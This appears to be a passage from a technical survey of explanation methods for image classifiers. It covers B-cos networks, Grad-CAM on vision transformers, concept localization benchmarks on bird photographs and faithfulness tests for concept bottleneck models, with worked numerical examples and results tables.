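An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights w with its input x. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the dot product by a power of the cosine between weights and input:

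B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x) |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit. With B = 2, the unit's output is smaller if its weights point in a different direction from the input. Suppose the input has two values, 3 for the wing and 4 for the belly, so its length is 5.

| Unit | Weights | Dot product | Cosine | Output for B = 2 | Effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing unit | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 | (0.6, 0) |
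| Belly unit | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | (0, 0.8) |

For a given input, the unit acts exactly like a linear unit whose effective weights are the fixed weights times the cosine.

A "crow" unit in the next layer has weights (0.6, 0.8) and receives (1.8, 3.2). The dot product is 3.64 and the cosine is 0.99, so the crow score is 3.61. Multiplying the effective weights of the two layers gives 0.357 for the wing and 0.635 for the belly. The wing therefore contributes 0.357 × 3 = 1.07 and the belly contributes 0.635 × 4 = 2.54, which add up to the crow score of 3.61.

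The same works for any number of layers. If W_l(x) holds the effective weights of layer l for image x, the class scores are

y = W_L(x) ⋯ W_2(x) W_1(x) x = W(x) x

and each pixel's contribution to a class is its value times its entry in that class's row of W(x).

*Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2023) points out that networks built from ordinary linear layers and ReLUs, without bias terms, also have an exact linear summary, but its maps are so noisy that they are hard to interpret. In B-cos networks, by contrast, training for high scores on the right class pulls the weights toward patterns that occur in images of that class, because a unit's output can't exceed the length of its input and reaches that limit only when weights and input point the same way. A larger B strengthens this pull. On CIFAR-10, a small dataset with ten classes, raising B from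 1.25 to 2.5 improved localization but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

When a class score is a sum of weights times pixel values, a crow's black wing could contribute nothing to it, because black pixels normally have the value zero. B-cos networks avoid this by storing each color twice, as r, g, b and as 1 − r, 1 − g, 1 − b.

Even an exact map can be hard to use. Some B-cos models learned to add a large positive contribution from the edges of the photograph to every class score, while the object lowered the scores of the wrong classes. The maps showed this correctly, but a reader would have taken the bright image border as the reason for "crow". Subtracting the average map over all classes removed the border, but Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training targets so that the models no longer learned to do this.

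### Attention and normalization in the B-cos transformer

Attention fits this scheme with little change. It computes A(X)VX, where X contains the tokens, V is the value matrix and A(X) contains the attention weights. If A(X) is held fixed at its value for a given image, the output is linear in X. The main B-cos transformer keeps ordinary queries, keys and values, and uses the B-cos transformation for the matrix that mixes the heads and for the other linear layers.

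Normalization divides a token by its standard deviation, which is also multiplication by a number that depends on the image. Normalization's learned additive term would add an amount to the score that doesn't come from any pixel, so Böhle and colleagues remove it, along with all other bias terms.

This transformer's designers could not remove the position vectors it adds to its tokens. Part of the class score comes from these vectors, so the pixel contributions do not quite add up to the score. The version in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, published a few months earlier, avoids this problem by putting learned position preferences into the attention calculation, where they change the attention weights without adding anything to the tokens.

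The next table shows ImageNet results for the main version, with and without four convolutional layers in front of the transformer. The change is relative to an ordinary transformer trained the same way.

| Size | Accuracy | Change | Localization | Accuracy with convolutions | Change | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 60.0% | −10.3 | 69.8% | 67.3% | −5.3 | 86.8% |
| Small | 69.2% | −5.2 | 72.1% | 74.5% | −1.2 | 87.4% |
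| Base | 74.4% | −0.9 | 74.6% | 77.1% | +0.3 | 86.5% |
| Large | 75.1% | −0.7 | 74.0% | 77.8% | −0.1 | 87.3% |

The larger models lose almost no accuracy, which looks much better than HiT's loss of 6 to 9 points on ImageNet. But these transformers trained for only 90 epochs, and the ordinary base model reached just 75.3%, far below DeiT3-B. Longer training may increase the accuracy loss, as it did for the convolutional ResNet-50, where the loss grew from 0.2 to 1.4 points.

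The localization figures were measured on a grid of four photographs, each from a different class. The score is the share of positive contributions to a class that falls on the right photograph, and chance is 25%. Attention rollout, which ignores the class, scores exactly 25% on average. The test was somewhat easier for the transformers than a full four-photograph grid would be, because Böhle and colleagues moved a window the size of one photograph across the grid. Four of the nine window positions contained only one photograph, so no contribution could fall on a wrong one.

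### FaCT: concepts inside a B-cos network

A B-cos map shows where the evidence is, but not what it consists of. *FaCT*, by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, adds that information by placing a sparse autoencoder, like the one in *Discover-then-Name*, inside a trained B-cos network without changing the network's weights. FaCT's autoencoder works at every position of the feature grid and keeps only the largest concept activations at each, usually 8 to 32. The later layers receive features rebuilt from these activations instead of the originals, so the class score depends on the image only through the concepts. There are 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, shared by all classes.

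Because the later layers are B-cos layers, the class score is an exact sum of concept contributions. The autoencoder has no bias terms, so each concept activation is also a sum of pixel contributions. For example, the researchers traced 4.3% of a school bus's score to a "yellow" concept, and traced that concept to the yellow pixels. For a basketball photograph that the model labeled "volleyball", they found that concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs supported both classes, an overlap that a heat map of either class could not have shown.

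The sums explain the score of the network with the autoencoder, not the score of the original B-cos network, because the reconstruction loses some information. The transformer version starts from a B-cos transformer with added position vectors, so its pixel sums should be incomplete in the same way. The position vectors don't affect the sum from concepts to class, because they enter before the concept layer.

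Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks, for two convolutional networks and one small transformer. B-cos itself also lowers accuracy, by 1.2 points for that type of transformer, so the two drops add up.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used DINOv2 features to measure whether a concept marks the same kind of thing in different images. For each image, they averaged the features over the pixels that the concept's map highlights. The consistency score is the similarity of these averages across images minus the similarity obtained with random maps. In the third of four blocks of a DenseNet, a convolutional network, the score was 0.11 for the B-cos network's own feature channels and 0.39 for FaCT's concepts.

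The transformer's consistency also improved clearly. Its concepts in the last two of ten blocks include the beak of a junco (a small songbird), car wheels, branches and bathroom tiles. In the fourth block, the autoencoder had to keep 64 concepts per position because keeping fewer reduced accuracy too much.

The consistency score needs no part annotations, which would miss concepts like "shoreline". But it was computed only on the 5% of images that activated a concept most, so it could miss a concept responding to something else at lower strengths. DINOv2's patch features also carry information from their surroundings, so similar scenes may make two maps look alike.

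In a user study, 38 volunteers rated concepts from the DenseNet for interpretability on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts far higher than the B-cos channels in both early and late layers. All 38 ranked the late-layer concepts in rough agreement with the consistency score, and for 20 of them the agreement was strong. Early-layer concepts were rated about half a point higher when the pixel maps were added to the example images, but the published comparison covers only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without the maps. A group picked for its low ratings tends to score higher when other people rate it, so the maps may account for only part of the increase.

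Ratings measure plausibility, so the team tested faithfulness by deleting concepts in order of their contribution and recording how fast the class score fell. It fell faster than when two older importance measures set the order, though the team had to compute one of these, the Sobol index, with far fewer samples than usual because there were so many concepts. In early layers, deleting a handful of concepts destroyed accuracy. These concepts were active in every image, so they work much like a bias term and explain little about any particular image. FaCT's ordering still did best when the team exempted them from deletion. The deletion tests, like the user study, used convolutional networks, so they don't show how well the contributions rank concepts in the transformer.

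### What an exact sum predicts about removal

It is tempting to read a contribution of 2.54 from the belly as "without the belly, the score would be 2.54 lower". The sum doesn't imply this. If we set input k to zero and call the new image x′, the class score falls by

W_k(x) x_k + Σ_{i≠k} (W_i(x) − W_i(x′)) x_i

The first term is the contribution shown on the map. The second is the change in the effective weights of everything else, which the map does not show.

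In the B-cos example, the second term is tiny for the crow score. Removing the wing lowers the score by 1.05 and removing the belly lowers it by 2.53, almost exactly their contributions. But the belly contributes nothing to the wing unit, and removing it still raises that unit's output from 1.8 to 3, because the input becomes (3, 0), which points in the same direction as the unit's weights.

Multiplying each input by its gradient gives another exact sum here, because a B-cos unit's output doubles when all its inputs double.

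| For the wing unit | Wing | Belly | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contribution | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Input times gradient | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.80 |
| Fall in output when removed | 1.80 | −1.20 | |

Both maps sum exactly to the class score. The B-cos map predicts the effect of removing the wing, and the gradient map comes close to predicting the effect of removing the belly. An exact sum therefore can't explain why a map correctly predicts the effect of a removal.

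The difference between these two maps has a general form. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, split the derivative of a transformer layer into two parts:

derivative = effective weights + change of the effective weights with the input

B-cos maps use only the first part, while gradients use both. In a grid test of localization on the same trained B-cos transformer, input times gradient scored 55.7% and the B-cos map scored 79.7%, so the second part is evidently large in these models.

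Wróbel and colleagues also drop the second part, which they regard as unstable, and average the effective weights over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image. This raised the localization score to 84.0%. Because the averaged weights come from many slightly different images, they generally no longer reproduce the class score of the original image. A map can therefore localize better even when it is no longer exact, so good localization is not evidence of exactness.

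In HiT, removing a patch comes closer to subtracting its contribution from the class score, because each patch's value vectors depend on that patch alone (apart from pooling). But the attention weights still depend on the other patches. Removing a patch with a near-zero value vector can therefore change the score a lot, because its attention weight shifts to the other patches, while HiT's map would show only the patch's own tiny contribution. In a network with several layers, removing the patch also changes the class token, which changes the attention weights in later layers.

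Each patch's contribution would match the fall in the class score when that patch is removed if each term depended only on its own patch and an empty patch contributed nothing. The convolutional network BagNet comes close to this because it averages class evidence from small regions. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) tested how much this property helps. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16 patches, removed one patch at a time, and computed the rank correlation between the fall in the class score and the patch's total on the attribution map. Before the test, they trained each model further with one random patch missing from half of the images, so that the gaps themselves would not disrupt its predictions.

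BagNet's maps reached a correlation of 0.797, compared with 0.25 for the best general-purpose explanation method on an ordinary ResNet-50. A B-cos ResNet-50 also clearly outperformed the standard methods, so its exact sums carry information about the effect of removing a patch, although the algebra doesn't guarantee this. Most explanation methods did worse on ViT-B/16 than on the ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues did not test a B-cos transformer, in which removing a patch can also change the effective weights through attention.

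BagNet paid for its locality with accuracy, at 68.4% after the extra training compared with 75.8% for the B-cos ResNet-50 and 82.7% for ViT-B/16.

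## Convolutional and transformer backbones compared

Most of the concept models described so far use a standard backbone rather than a special network like BagNet or HiT. On bird photographs, the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer makes little difference to accuracy. It has a much larger effect on whether a concept's heat map falls on the right body part and on which explanation tools work at all.

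### Concept localization on eight backbones

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared five kinds of concept bottleneck model on CUB, each with five convolutional and three transformer backbones. In one example of the problem they wanted to measure, a standard model gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4%, but the heat map for that concept was brightest on the bird's underside. When they removed the head from the photograph, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

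To score a model, they cropped each photograph to the bird and resized it. For each concept tied to a body part, they drew a box of 90 × 90 pixels centered on the brightest point of the concept's heat map, and counted a hit if the annotated part lay inside the box. The localization score averages the hits over all photographs that show the concept, and then over all concepts.

| Model | Localization, convolutional | Localization, transformers | Class accuracy, convolutional | Class accuracy, transformers |
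|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 18.9–26.2% | 11.7–13.7% | 77.2–80.4% | 78.3–81.5% |
| Hard bottleneck | 20.6–28.1% | 10.4–15.8% | 76.9–81.0% | 79.4–82.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 28.1–32.3% | 12.0–18.4% | 77.8–79.8% | 77.6–81.2% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | 34.1–46.4% | 10.7–16.2% | 77.3–80.8% | 78.6–82.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' full prototype model | 62.8–70.5% | 42.4–47.2% | 78.6–82.6% | 81.4–83.7% |

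The hard bottleneck passes yes-or-no concept values to the classifier instead of graded scores. The post-hoc bottleneck adds concept directions to an already trained network.

In every row, the best transformer localizes concepts worse than the worst convolutional network, while class accuracy is about the same or slightly higher. Swin-S, the most accurate of the eight backbones, has the lowest localization score with both the standard model and the full prototype model.

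The table doesn't include random maps, but we can estimate their score. If the images have the usual 224 × 224 pixels, the box covers 16% of the area, so a randomly placed box would contain a given point at most 16% of the time. The standard model's scores on transformers are therefore no better than chance. Either its concept scores depend on the wrong parts of the bird, or the heat maps don't show what the concept scores depend on.

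### The gap without Grad-CAM++

The low scores may partly reflect the method used to produce the heat maps. For the four older models, Huang and colleagues used Grad-CAM++, a gradient-based method, because it gave the best results among the related methods they tried. A later benchmark found that Grad-CAM++ fails on some transformers.

The gap between backbones also appears in the prototype model, whose maps don't use gradients, so it is not just a failure of Grad-CAM++. Like ProtoPNet, the model keeps each prototype's highest similarity to any position in the backbone's final feature grid. A linear layer then turns the similarities of all 2,000 prototypes into concept scores. Each concept's map averages the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest weights for that concept. In its basic form, the model scored 43.2–47.2% with the convolutional backbones and 30.2–34.7% with the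 transformers.

The full model has three more training terms:

- One makes the similarities between positions in the last layer match those in an early layer, which is closer to the pixels.
- One flips or rotates the photograph and trains the features to flip or rotate with it.
- One pulls together the maps of concepts about the same body part and pushes apart those of concepts about different parts.

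Together, the three training terms that reward spatial order raised the average localization score by 22 points on the convolutional backbones but only 12 on the transformers, so the gap between the two grew from 12 to 22 points. Such training evidently works less well on a transformer, at least with these terms.

The full model's scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear. The third term trains the maps toward something close to what the benchmark measures, although it uses no part positions. The maps also show only ten of the 2,000 prototypes, chosen by the weights rather than by how much each prototype contributed to the score for this photograph. A removal test gives some independent support. When the team set the pixels of the relevant body part to zero, the full model's concept accuracy fell much more than the basic model's. But that test compares two versions of the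 model rather than two kinds of backbone.

Huang and colleagues suspect that earlier models localize badly because they average the features over the whole image before predicting concepts. This may explain why prototypes help on both kinds of backbone, but it can't explain why the backbones differ, because they still differ without the averaging. A likelier reason is that a transformer's tokens exchange information across the image in every layer, so the final token that best matches a wing prototype may lie outside the wing. A ResNet's final features can also depend on most of the image, so this is a difference of degree. Saralajew and colleagues tested the effect of locality more directly by limiting the receptive field.

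### Accuracy and the concepts that neurons respond to

ResNet-34 and DeiT-S can be compared fairly directly because each has about 22 million weights and both were pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either, but ResNet-34 had much higher localization scores. As ordinary bird classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-S reached 82.3% and 82.2% accuracy, respectively. With the standard concept bottleneck, their accuracies were 79.1% and 79.6%, and their localization scores were 21.1% and 12.4%. With the full prototype model, their localization scores were 70.5% and 46.3%.

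Larger differences in accuracy usually come with differences in pretraining. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four backbones on uncropped CUB photographs in *From Colors to Classes*. Accuracy was 87% for DINOv2, 84% for a vision transformer pretrained with class labels, 80% for CLIP's transformer and 76% for ResNet-50. The three transformers have the same basic architecture, so the seven-point range among them comes mainly from pretraining. The ResNet was also pretrained on the smallest dataset, so its last place is weak evidence against convolution.

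The same study compared the concepts inside the networks. For each neuron, the team found the images that activated it most and used CLIP to choose the best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. They kept only the neurons whose label fit better than the average for their layer. In ResNet-50 and the four transformers they examined, early layers responded mostly to colors, middle layers to textures and materials, and late layers to objects, animals and plants. The ResNet had a larger share of texture neurons in its middle layers, and the transformers had more neurons for objects and nature.

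This makes it unlikely that transformers' poor localization of concepts comes from learning entirely different concepts. However, CLIP compares each word with whole photographs, so the labels don't show which part of an image a neuron responds to. More than half of the transformer neurons also have no label.

### What Grad-CAM computes

Grad-CAM, the simpler method behind Grad-CAM++, starts from a grid of features with several channels. Let A_kp be the value of channel k at position p, y the class score and Z the number of positions. The method averages each channel's gradient over all positions, then uses the averages as weights:

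α_k = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂y/∂A_kp
map_p = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_kp)

Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.25. At three positions, the first channel has values 3, 1 and 0, and the second has 0, 1 and 4. The weighted sums are 1.5, 0.25 and −1, and the ReLU sets the last to 0. The map is strongest at the first position and omits the evidence against the class at the third.

In a ResNet, the method fits the architecture exactly. The classifier averages each channel over the grid and multiplies the average by a weight w_k, so

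y = Σ_k w_k (1/Z) Σ_p A_kp

apart from a constant. The gradient is w_k/Z at every position, so averaging it loses nothing. Before the ReLU, the map's values add up to the class score. This exactness applies only to the last step of the network. The features at a position can still contain information from elsewhere, so an exact map of the grid is not an exact map of the photograph.

### Why a transformer has no single Grad-CAM

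In ViT-B/16, the classifier uses only the class token, so standard Grad-CAM produces a blank map. Getting a usable map requires taking features from elsewhere in the network or changing how Grad-CAM computes its weights.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each layer that could supply the features: the tokens after the first normalization, the attention weights, the outputs of the heads, the tokens after the second normalization, the output of the small two-layer network, and the finished tokens. The weights for these features can come from the average gradient of the patch tokens or from the gradient of the class token. With twelve layers, this gives 6 × 2 × 12 = 144 possible maps, before any choice about how to combine the heads.

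The choices affect what the maps highlight. For one correctly classified photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Maps from middle layers often looked more convincing than those from the last layer, but that is no reason to think they are more faithful.

One of these versions uses the finished tokens of the last layer and takes the class token's gradient as the weights. If we leave out the final normalization, this gradient is the classifier's weight vector for the class, so the method is the familiar calculation of the score each patch token would get from the class head. Schaffer and colleagues found that these scores are higher on the background than on the object in several models, including DeiT-S. A user of this version could therefore get an inverted map even if the code is correct.

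Papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to transformers rarely explain which version they used. Of 175 such papers that Wall and colleagues examined, 101 (58%) cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 (15%) justified their adaptation or cited a source for it. Another 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited nothing for the method. The sample covers only a few publishers, but it includes major computer vision conferences. Unless a paper reports the layer, the features and the source of the gradient, readers can't reproduce the map or rule out that someone chose it because it looked good.

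### Thirteen methods on eight backbones

In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods on eight backbones, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They used one fixed version of Grad-CAM for each backbone. The ViT-B/16 version used the tokens after the first normalization in the last layer, which still influence the class token.

The next table shows how often each map hit the object's box in the pointing game and what share of its highlighting fell within the object's exact outline.

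| Backbone | Grad-CAM, box hits | Grad-CAM++, box hits | Grad-CAM, share in outline | Grad-CAM++, share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| ViT-B/16 (attention across the image) | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| PVT-v2 (attention to a shrunken grid) | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
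| MaxViT-S (local blocks and a sparse grid) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| MobileViT-v2 (convolution and attention) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Random | about 0.61 | about 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

On ViT-B/16, the brightest point of a Grad-CAM++ map falls inside the object's bounding box less often than a random point would. However, 44% of the map's highlighting falls on the object, compared with 18% expected by chance, so the maps contain some information about where the object is even though their brightest point is unreliable. The CUB benchmark uses only the brightest point, so its scores for the older concept models on DeiT, which closely resembles ViT-B/16, are probably too low.

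A method that does well on a convolutional network may do badly on a transformer. The researchers ranked the methods by box hits on each backbone and compared the rankings in pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. The rankings also change under the outline measure, where VarGrad, which adds noise to the image many times and measures how much the gradients vary, equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight backbones.

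Attention rollout and AttnLRP could run only on ViT-B/16, where they hit the box 64% and 83% of the time. Rollout was the most stable method when the image changed slightly, scoring 0.09 against 1.94 for Grad-CAM (lower is more stable). But its maps are nearly flat, and a completely flat map would be perfectly stable.

The benchmark can't separate the effect of architecture from that of model size, because the models range from about 9 million to 88 million weights. Nishankar and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about which methods fail where, not about how large the differences are. Grad-CAM, for example, scores 0.70 on the smaller of the two EfficientViT models and 0.55 on the larger, although both have the same design. The study also includes only one plain vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Schaffer and colleagues found that DeiT-S and DeiT-B gave opposite patch maps, so one model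 is weak evidence about the whole family.

The study also provides little evidence about faithfulness. Its main test correlates the importance of randomly chosen pixels with the change in output when those pixels are altered. The averages for all methods and backbones fell between −0.07 and 0.09, and the test couldn't distinguish the methods statistically. One possible reason is that the study took the absolute value of every map first. If a region lowers the class score by 3, removing it should raise the score, but the converted map gives the region a value of +3, as if it supported the class. The patch-removal test by Hesse and colleagues is more informative. In that test, most methods did worse on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50.

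### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Grad-CAM gives every position in a channel the same weight. Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own, using higher derivatives of the class score. If a is the second derivative at a position and b is the sum of the channel's activations times the third derivative, the weight is

a / (2a + b)

With a = 1, the weight is 0.5 when b = 0, 10 when b = −1.9, and −10 when b = −2.1. A tiny change in the image can therefore reverse the weight's sign when the denominator is close to zero.

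Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens more often when attention connects all positions, because the third derivatives then depend on many tokens and vary in sign. Their stability scores mostly fit this argument. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 0.21 on Swin-B, whose attention is local, but 17.2 on ViT-B/16, whose attention is global. The EfficientViT result fits less well, because its attention is also global but the two methods were about equally unstable on it.

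Most of the 17.2 figure comes from a few images. In a repeat on 100 images, the median for ViT-B/16 was 2.0, but the worst image scored 523. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of the 100 images. The repeat also used a different implementation, and the average for plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 dropped from 1.94 to 0.27. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this drop to the choice of software and feature layer, so papers should report both.

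### What windowed and hybrid transformers regain and lose

Several newer transformers restore some of the structure of convolutional networks. In Swin, a patch attends only to patches in the same small window. The next layer shifts the windows so information can cross their borders, and the network merges neighboring patches between stages. In PVT, every patch attends to a shrunken version of the grid. MaxViT alternates between attention within local blocks and attention over a sparse grid that spans the image, and MobileViT combines attention with convolutions.

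These networks end with a grid of features instead of a class token. Swin's classifier averages this grid just as a ResNet's does, so Grad-CAM can be applied to the grid in the same way, and its weights have exactly the same meaning. Grad-CAM maps are also as stable on Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MobileViT-v2 as on ResNet-50. Swin's patch merging also produces features at several scales, which may be why ASCENT-ViT's scale features barely improved accuracy on Swin.

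The tradeoff is that tools designed for plain transformers do not work on these models. Rollout needs a class token and attention tables that cover the same tokens in every layer. The published AttnLRP software has rules for ordinary attention but not for windows, shrunken grids or linear attention, so Nishankar and colleagues left those results blank. They also found VarGrad extremely unstable on Swin-B, with a score of 73.5 compared with 0.86 on PVT-v2, although a few images with extreme values account for much of the Swin-B average. They suggest that noise causes sudden jumps at the window borders, but they did not test this.

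The final grid is coarse as well. Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S each end with 7 × 7 positions, so one position covers 32 × 32 pixels of a standard image. ViT-B/16 has four times as many positions. Enlarging a map made from a 7 × 7 grid makes it look smooth but can't recover the outline of a beak smaller than one cell.

More importantly, ending with a spatial grid doesn't guarantee that a backbone's evidence is local. Swin's shifting and merging spread information between windows, and Swin-S had the worst concept localization in the benchmark of Huang and colleagues. Grad-CAM++ is unlikely to be the only cause, because on Swin-B it was stable and hit the object's box every time. These results are compatible because a map that always peaks in the middle of the bird will hit a large box around the whole animal but usually miss the forehead. A tool's success at finding objects is therefore poor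 evidence that it can find the parts that concepts refer to.

EfficientViT loses local information in another way. Its linear attention replaces the softmax with a calculation that needs less compute, in which all positions use one shared summary of the keys and values. Although it also ends with a 7 × 7 grid, in a check on 20 images the strength of its features varied about half as much across the grid as in Swin. With features this even, Grad-CAM often peaks in the wrong place. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, still hit the box 92% of the time on both EfficientViT models. On these backbones, a method that traces the output back to the pixels seems a better choice than one that relies on the final grid.

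### Concept discovery on both kinds of backbone

Heat maps for whole classes are only part of the comparison. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* looks for named concepts in a trained network without changing it. For each class, a language model proposes 25 concepts, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP then scores every concept at every position of a grid, using a red circle to mark the position as in SALF-CBM. With these scores in a matrix S and the network's features in a matrix A, the method looks for nonnegative concept vectors W so that

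A ≈ S Wᵀ

For a new photograph, it keeps W fixed and finds the concept strengths that best reconstruct the features.

On a ResNet-34, the concepts scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion. Higher is better for both, because deletion here measures how much performance drops when the top concepts are removed. The deletion score fell to 0.507 when the method learned its own maps instead of using CLIP's, so the test can be used to distinguish better concepts from worse ones on a ResNet.

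The class token is one reason the deletion score on ViT-B/16 was only 0.02. The method changes the patch tokens that enter the last layer but keeps the original class token, which already contains information from the previous eleven layers. The residual connection carries this information straight to the classifier, so deleting every "ear" concept from the patch tokens changes only what the last attention step adds to the class token. The paper therefore warns against comparing this deletion score with those of convolutional networks. The insertion score of 0.98 calls for the same caution, because the classifier can probably predict the right class from the class token before any concept is inserted.

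The maps can also highlight the wrong regions. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the map for "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile. Maps for concepts based on color, such as "yellow peel" on a banana, were more accurate. Convolutional backbones can produce poor maps too. With a ConvNeXt network and photographs of skin lesions, the deletion score was only 0.418, and most of the concept maps marked the edge of the lesion instead of the interior that dermatologists examine.

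In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) also found weaker concepts in transformers. They used a segmentation model to cut out examples of a concept, such as beaks, then computed the concept's vector by subtracting the average features of other segments from the average features of the beaks. They did this for three convolutional networks and two vision transformers.

| Measure on ImageNet | Convolutional networks | Vision transformers |
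|---|---|---|
| Concept insertion (higher is better) | 51.2–51.4 | 34.3–35.3 |
| Concept deletion (lower is better) | 8.7 | 10.4–10.5 |
| Similarity between vector and new examples of the concept | 0.67–0.69 | 0.51–0.53 |

The gap also appeared with three older methods for finding concepts, so it isn't specific to ConEx. Part of it may come from how the team extracts features. In a convolutional network, the team masks everything outside the beak in every layer, so the features describe little else. Removing patches from a transformer disturbs its attention, so there the team processes the whole photograph and averages the layer 6 tokens that overlap the beak. Those tokens already contain information from the rest of the bird and the background. The similarities also come from different feature spaces, and there is no random baseline to put them on a common scale.

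The averaged patch tokens gave better concept vectors than the class token. This makes them useful for studying which concepts a transformer has learned in general, although ConEx produces concept heat maps only for convolutional networks. Elisha and colleagues leave localized concept explanations for transformers as an open problem.

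## Testing whether concept scores track the evidence and the decision

Suppose a concept model labels a photograph "crow" and displays a high score for "black wing". The score explains the label if the label depends on the score and the score depends on the wing. Either condition can fail while the other holds. A model can compute an accurate wing score that has no effect on the label, or it can base the label on a "wing" score that comes from the bird's head.

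The tests described so far barely test whether concept scores track the image evidence and the class decision. Proposition 1 concerns only the link from score to label, and deletion tests of attention maps relate patches directly to the class, without involving the concepts. To test the link from score to label, researchers try to predict the class from the displayed scores alone, or change the scores and see whether the predicted class changes. To test the link from image to score, they check where in the image a score is highest, or cover the relevant part and measure how far the score falls.

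### High accuracy with meaningless concepts

Class accuracy can't show whether concept scores track the evidence or the decision, because a model with meaningless concepts can also be accurate. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept layer on a frozen backbone with random directions and trained only the final linear classifier. On CIFAR100, with CLIP's ResNet-50 as the backbone, accuracy approached that of the original network as they added random directions. Bottlenecks with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size. They found the same pattern on CUB with a ResNet-18.

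For example, suppose the backbone outputs two features, a and b, and the random "concepts" are c₁ = 2a + b and c₂ = a − b. Then a = (c₁ + c₂)/3 and b = (c₁ − 2c₂)/3, so a linear classifier can recover both features from the meaningless scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove more generally that if the features vary in only m independent directions, m random concepts are normally enough to recover them, even when the backbone outputs many more than m numbers.

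Tapli and colleagues tested whether their nonlinear concept layer makes accuracy more informative about the relevance of the concepts, using a ResNet-50 and 100 ImageNet classes. When they replaced the relevant concepts with random strings, the model's accuracy fell by about 25 points, while the accuracy of a purely linear version hardly changed. But the nonlinear model started at about 85%, so it still classified roughly 60% of the photographs correctly using scores for random strings. They also tried transformer backbones such as DINOv2, but compared them only on accuracy.

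Schmalwasser and colleagues used a more revealing test, which works when the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes is known. Their images were simple drawings whose class is a combination of shape, color and texture, such as "red striped square". If each score measures the concept it is named after, applying the correct rule to the scores should give the right class. The next table compares this rule with a trained classifier, using a small convolutional network as the backbone.

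| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

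The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row because it learns to compensate for wrong scores. With labels from Grounding DINO, the correct rule is barely more accurate than guessing among the 36 classes. The 85% concept accuracy in that row overstates how well the layer recognizes concepts, probably because few concepts apply to any one drawing, so a layer that marks nearly all of them as absent is usually right.

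Random label errors did little harm, while the errors of the pretrained models did a lot. For a linear concept layer, what matters is the average over images of

(assigned label − true label) × feature

If the errors are unrelated to the features, this average is zero and the layer still learns the right direction. If a labeling model marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the errors coincide with the water features, and the layer learns to detect water. On CUB, the errors of all three labeling models correlated with the backbone's features for the 50 concepts examined. The size of the failures in the table is probably not typical of photographs, because geometric shapes on a white background are unlike the images these models learned from.

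### What the CUB labels can support

Saralajew and colleagues audited where the accuracy of concept models on CUB comes from. They first compared the species-level labels that most models learn from with the original labels for each photograph. The two agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping just the pairs whose annotators were most certain, about 55% of the total, raised agreement to only 84%. In almost two-thirds of the disagreements, the annotator marked a concept as present but the species-level label was "absent".

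A model whose concept predictions matched the annotator's labels for every photograph would be about 82% accurate on the species-level labels. Standard concept models reach about 95%. Some of the difference may come from annotators' mistakes, and much of the rest may come from models inferring the attributes from the species.

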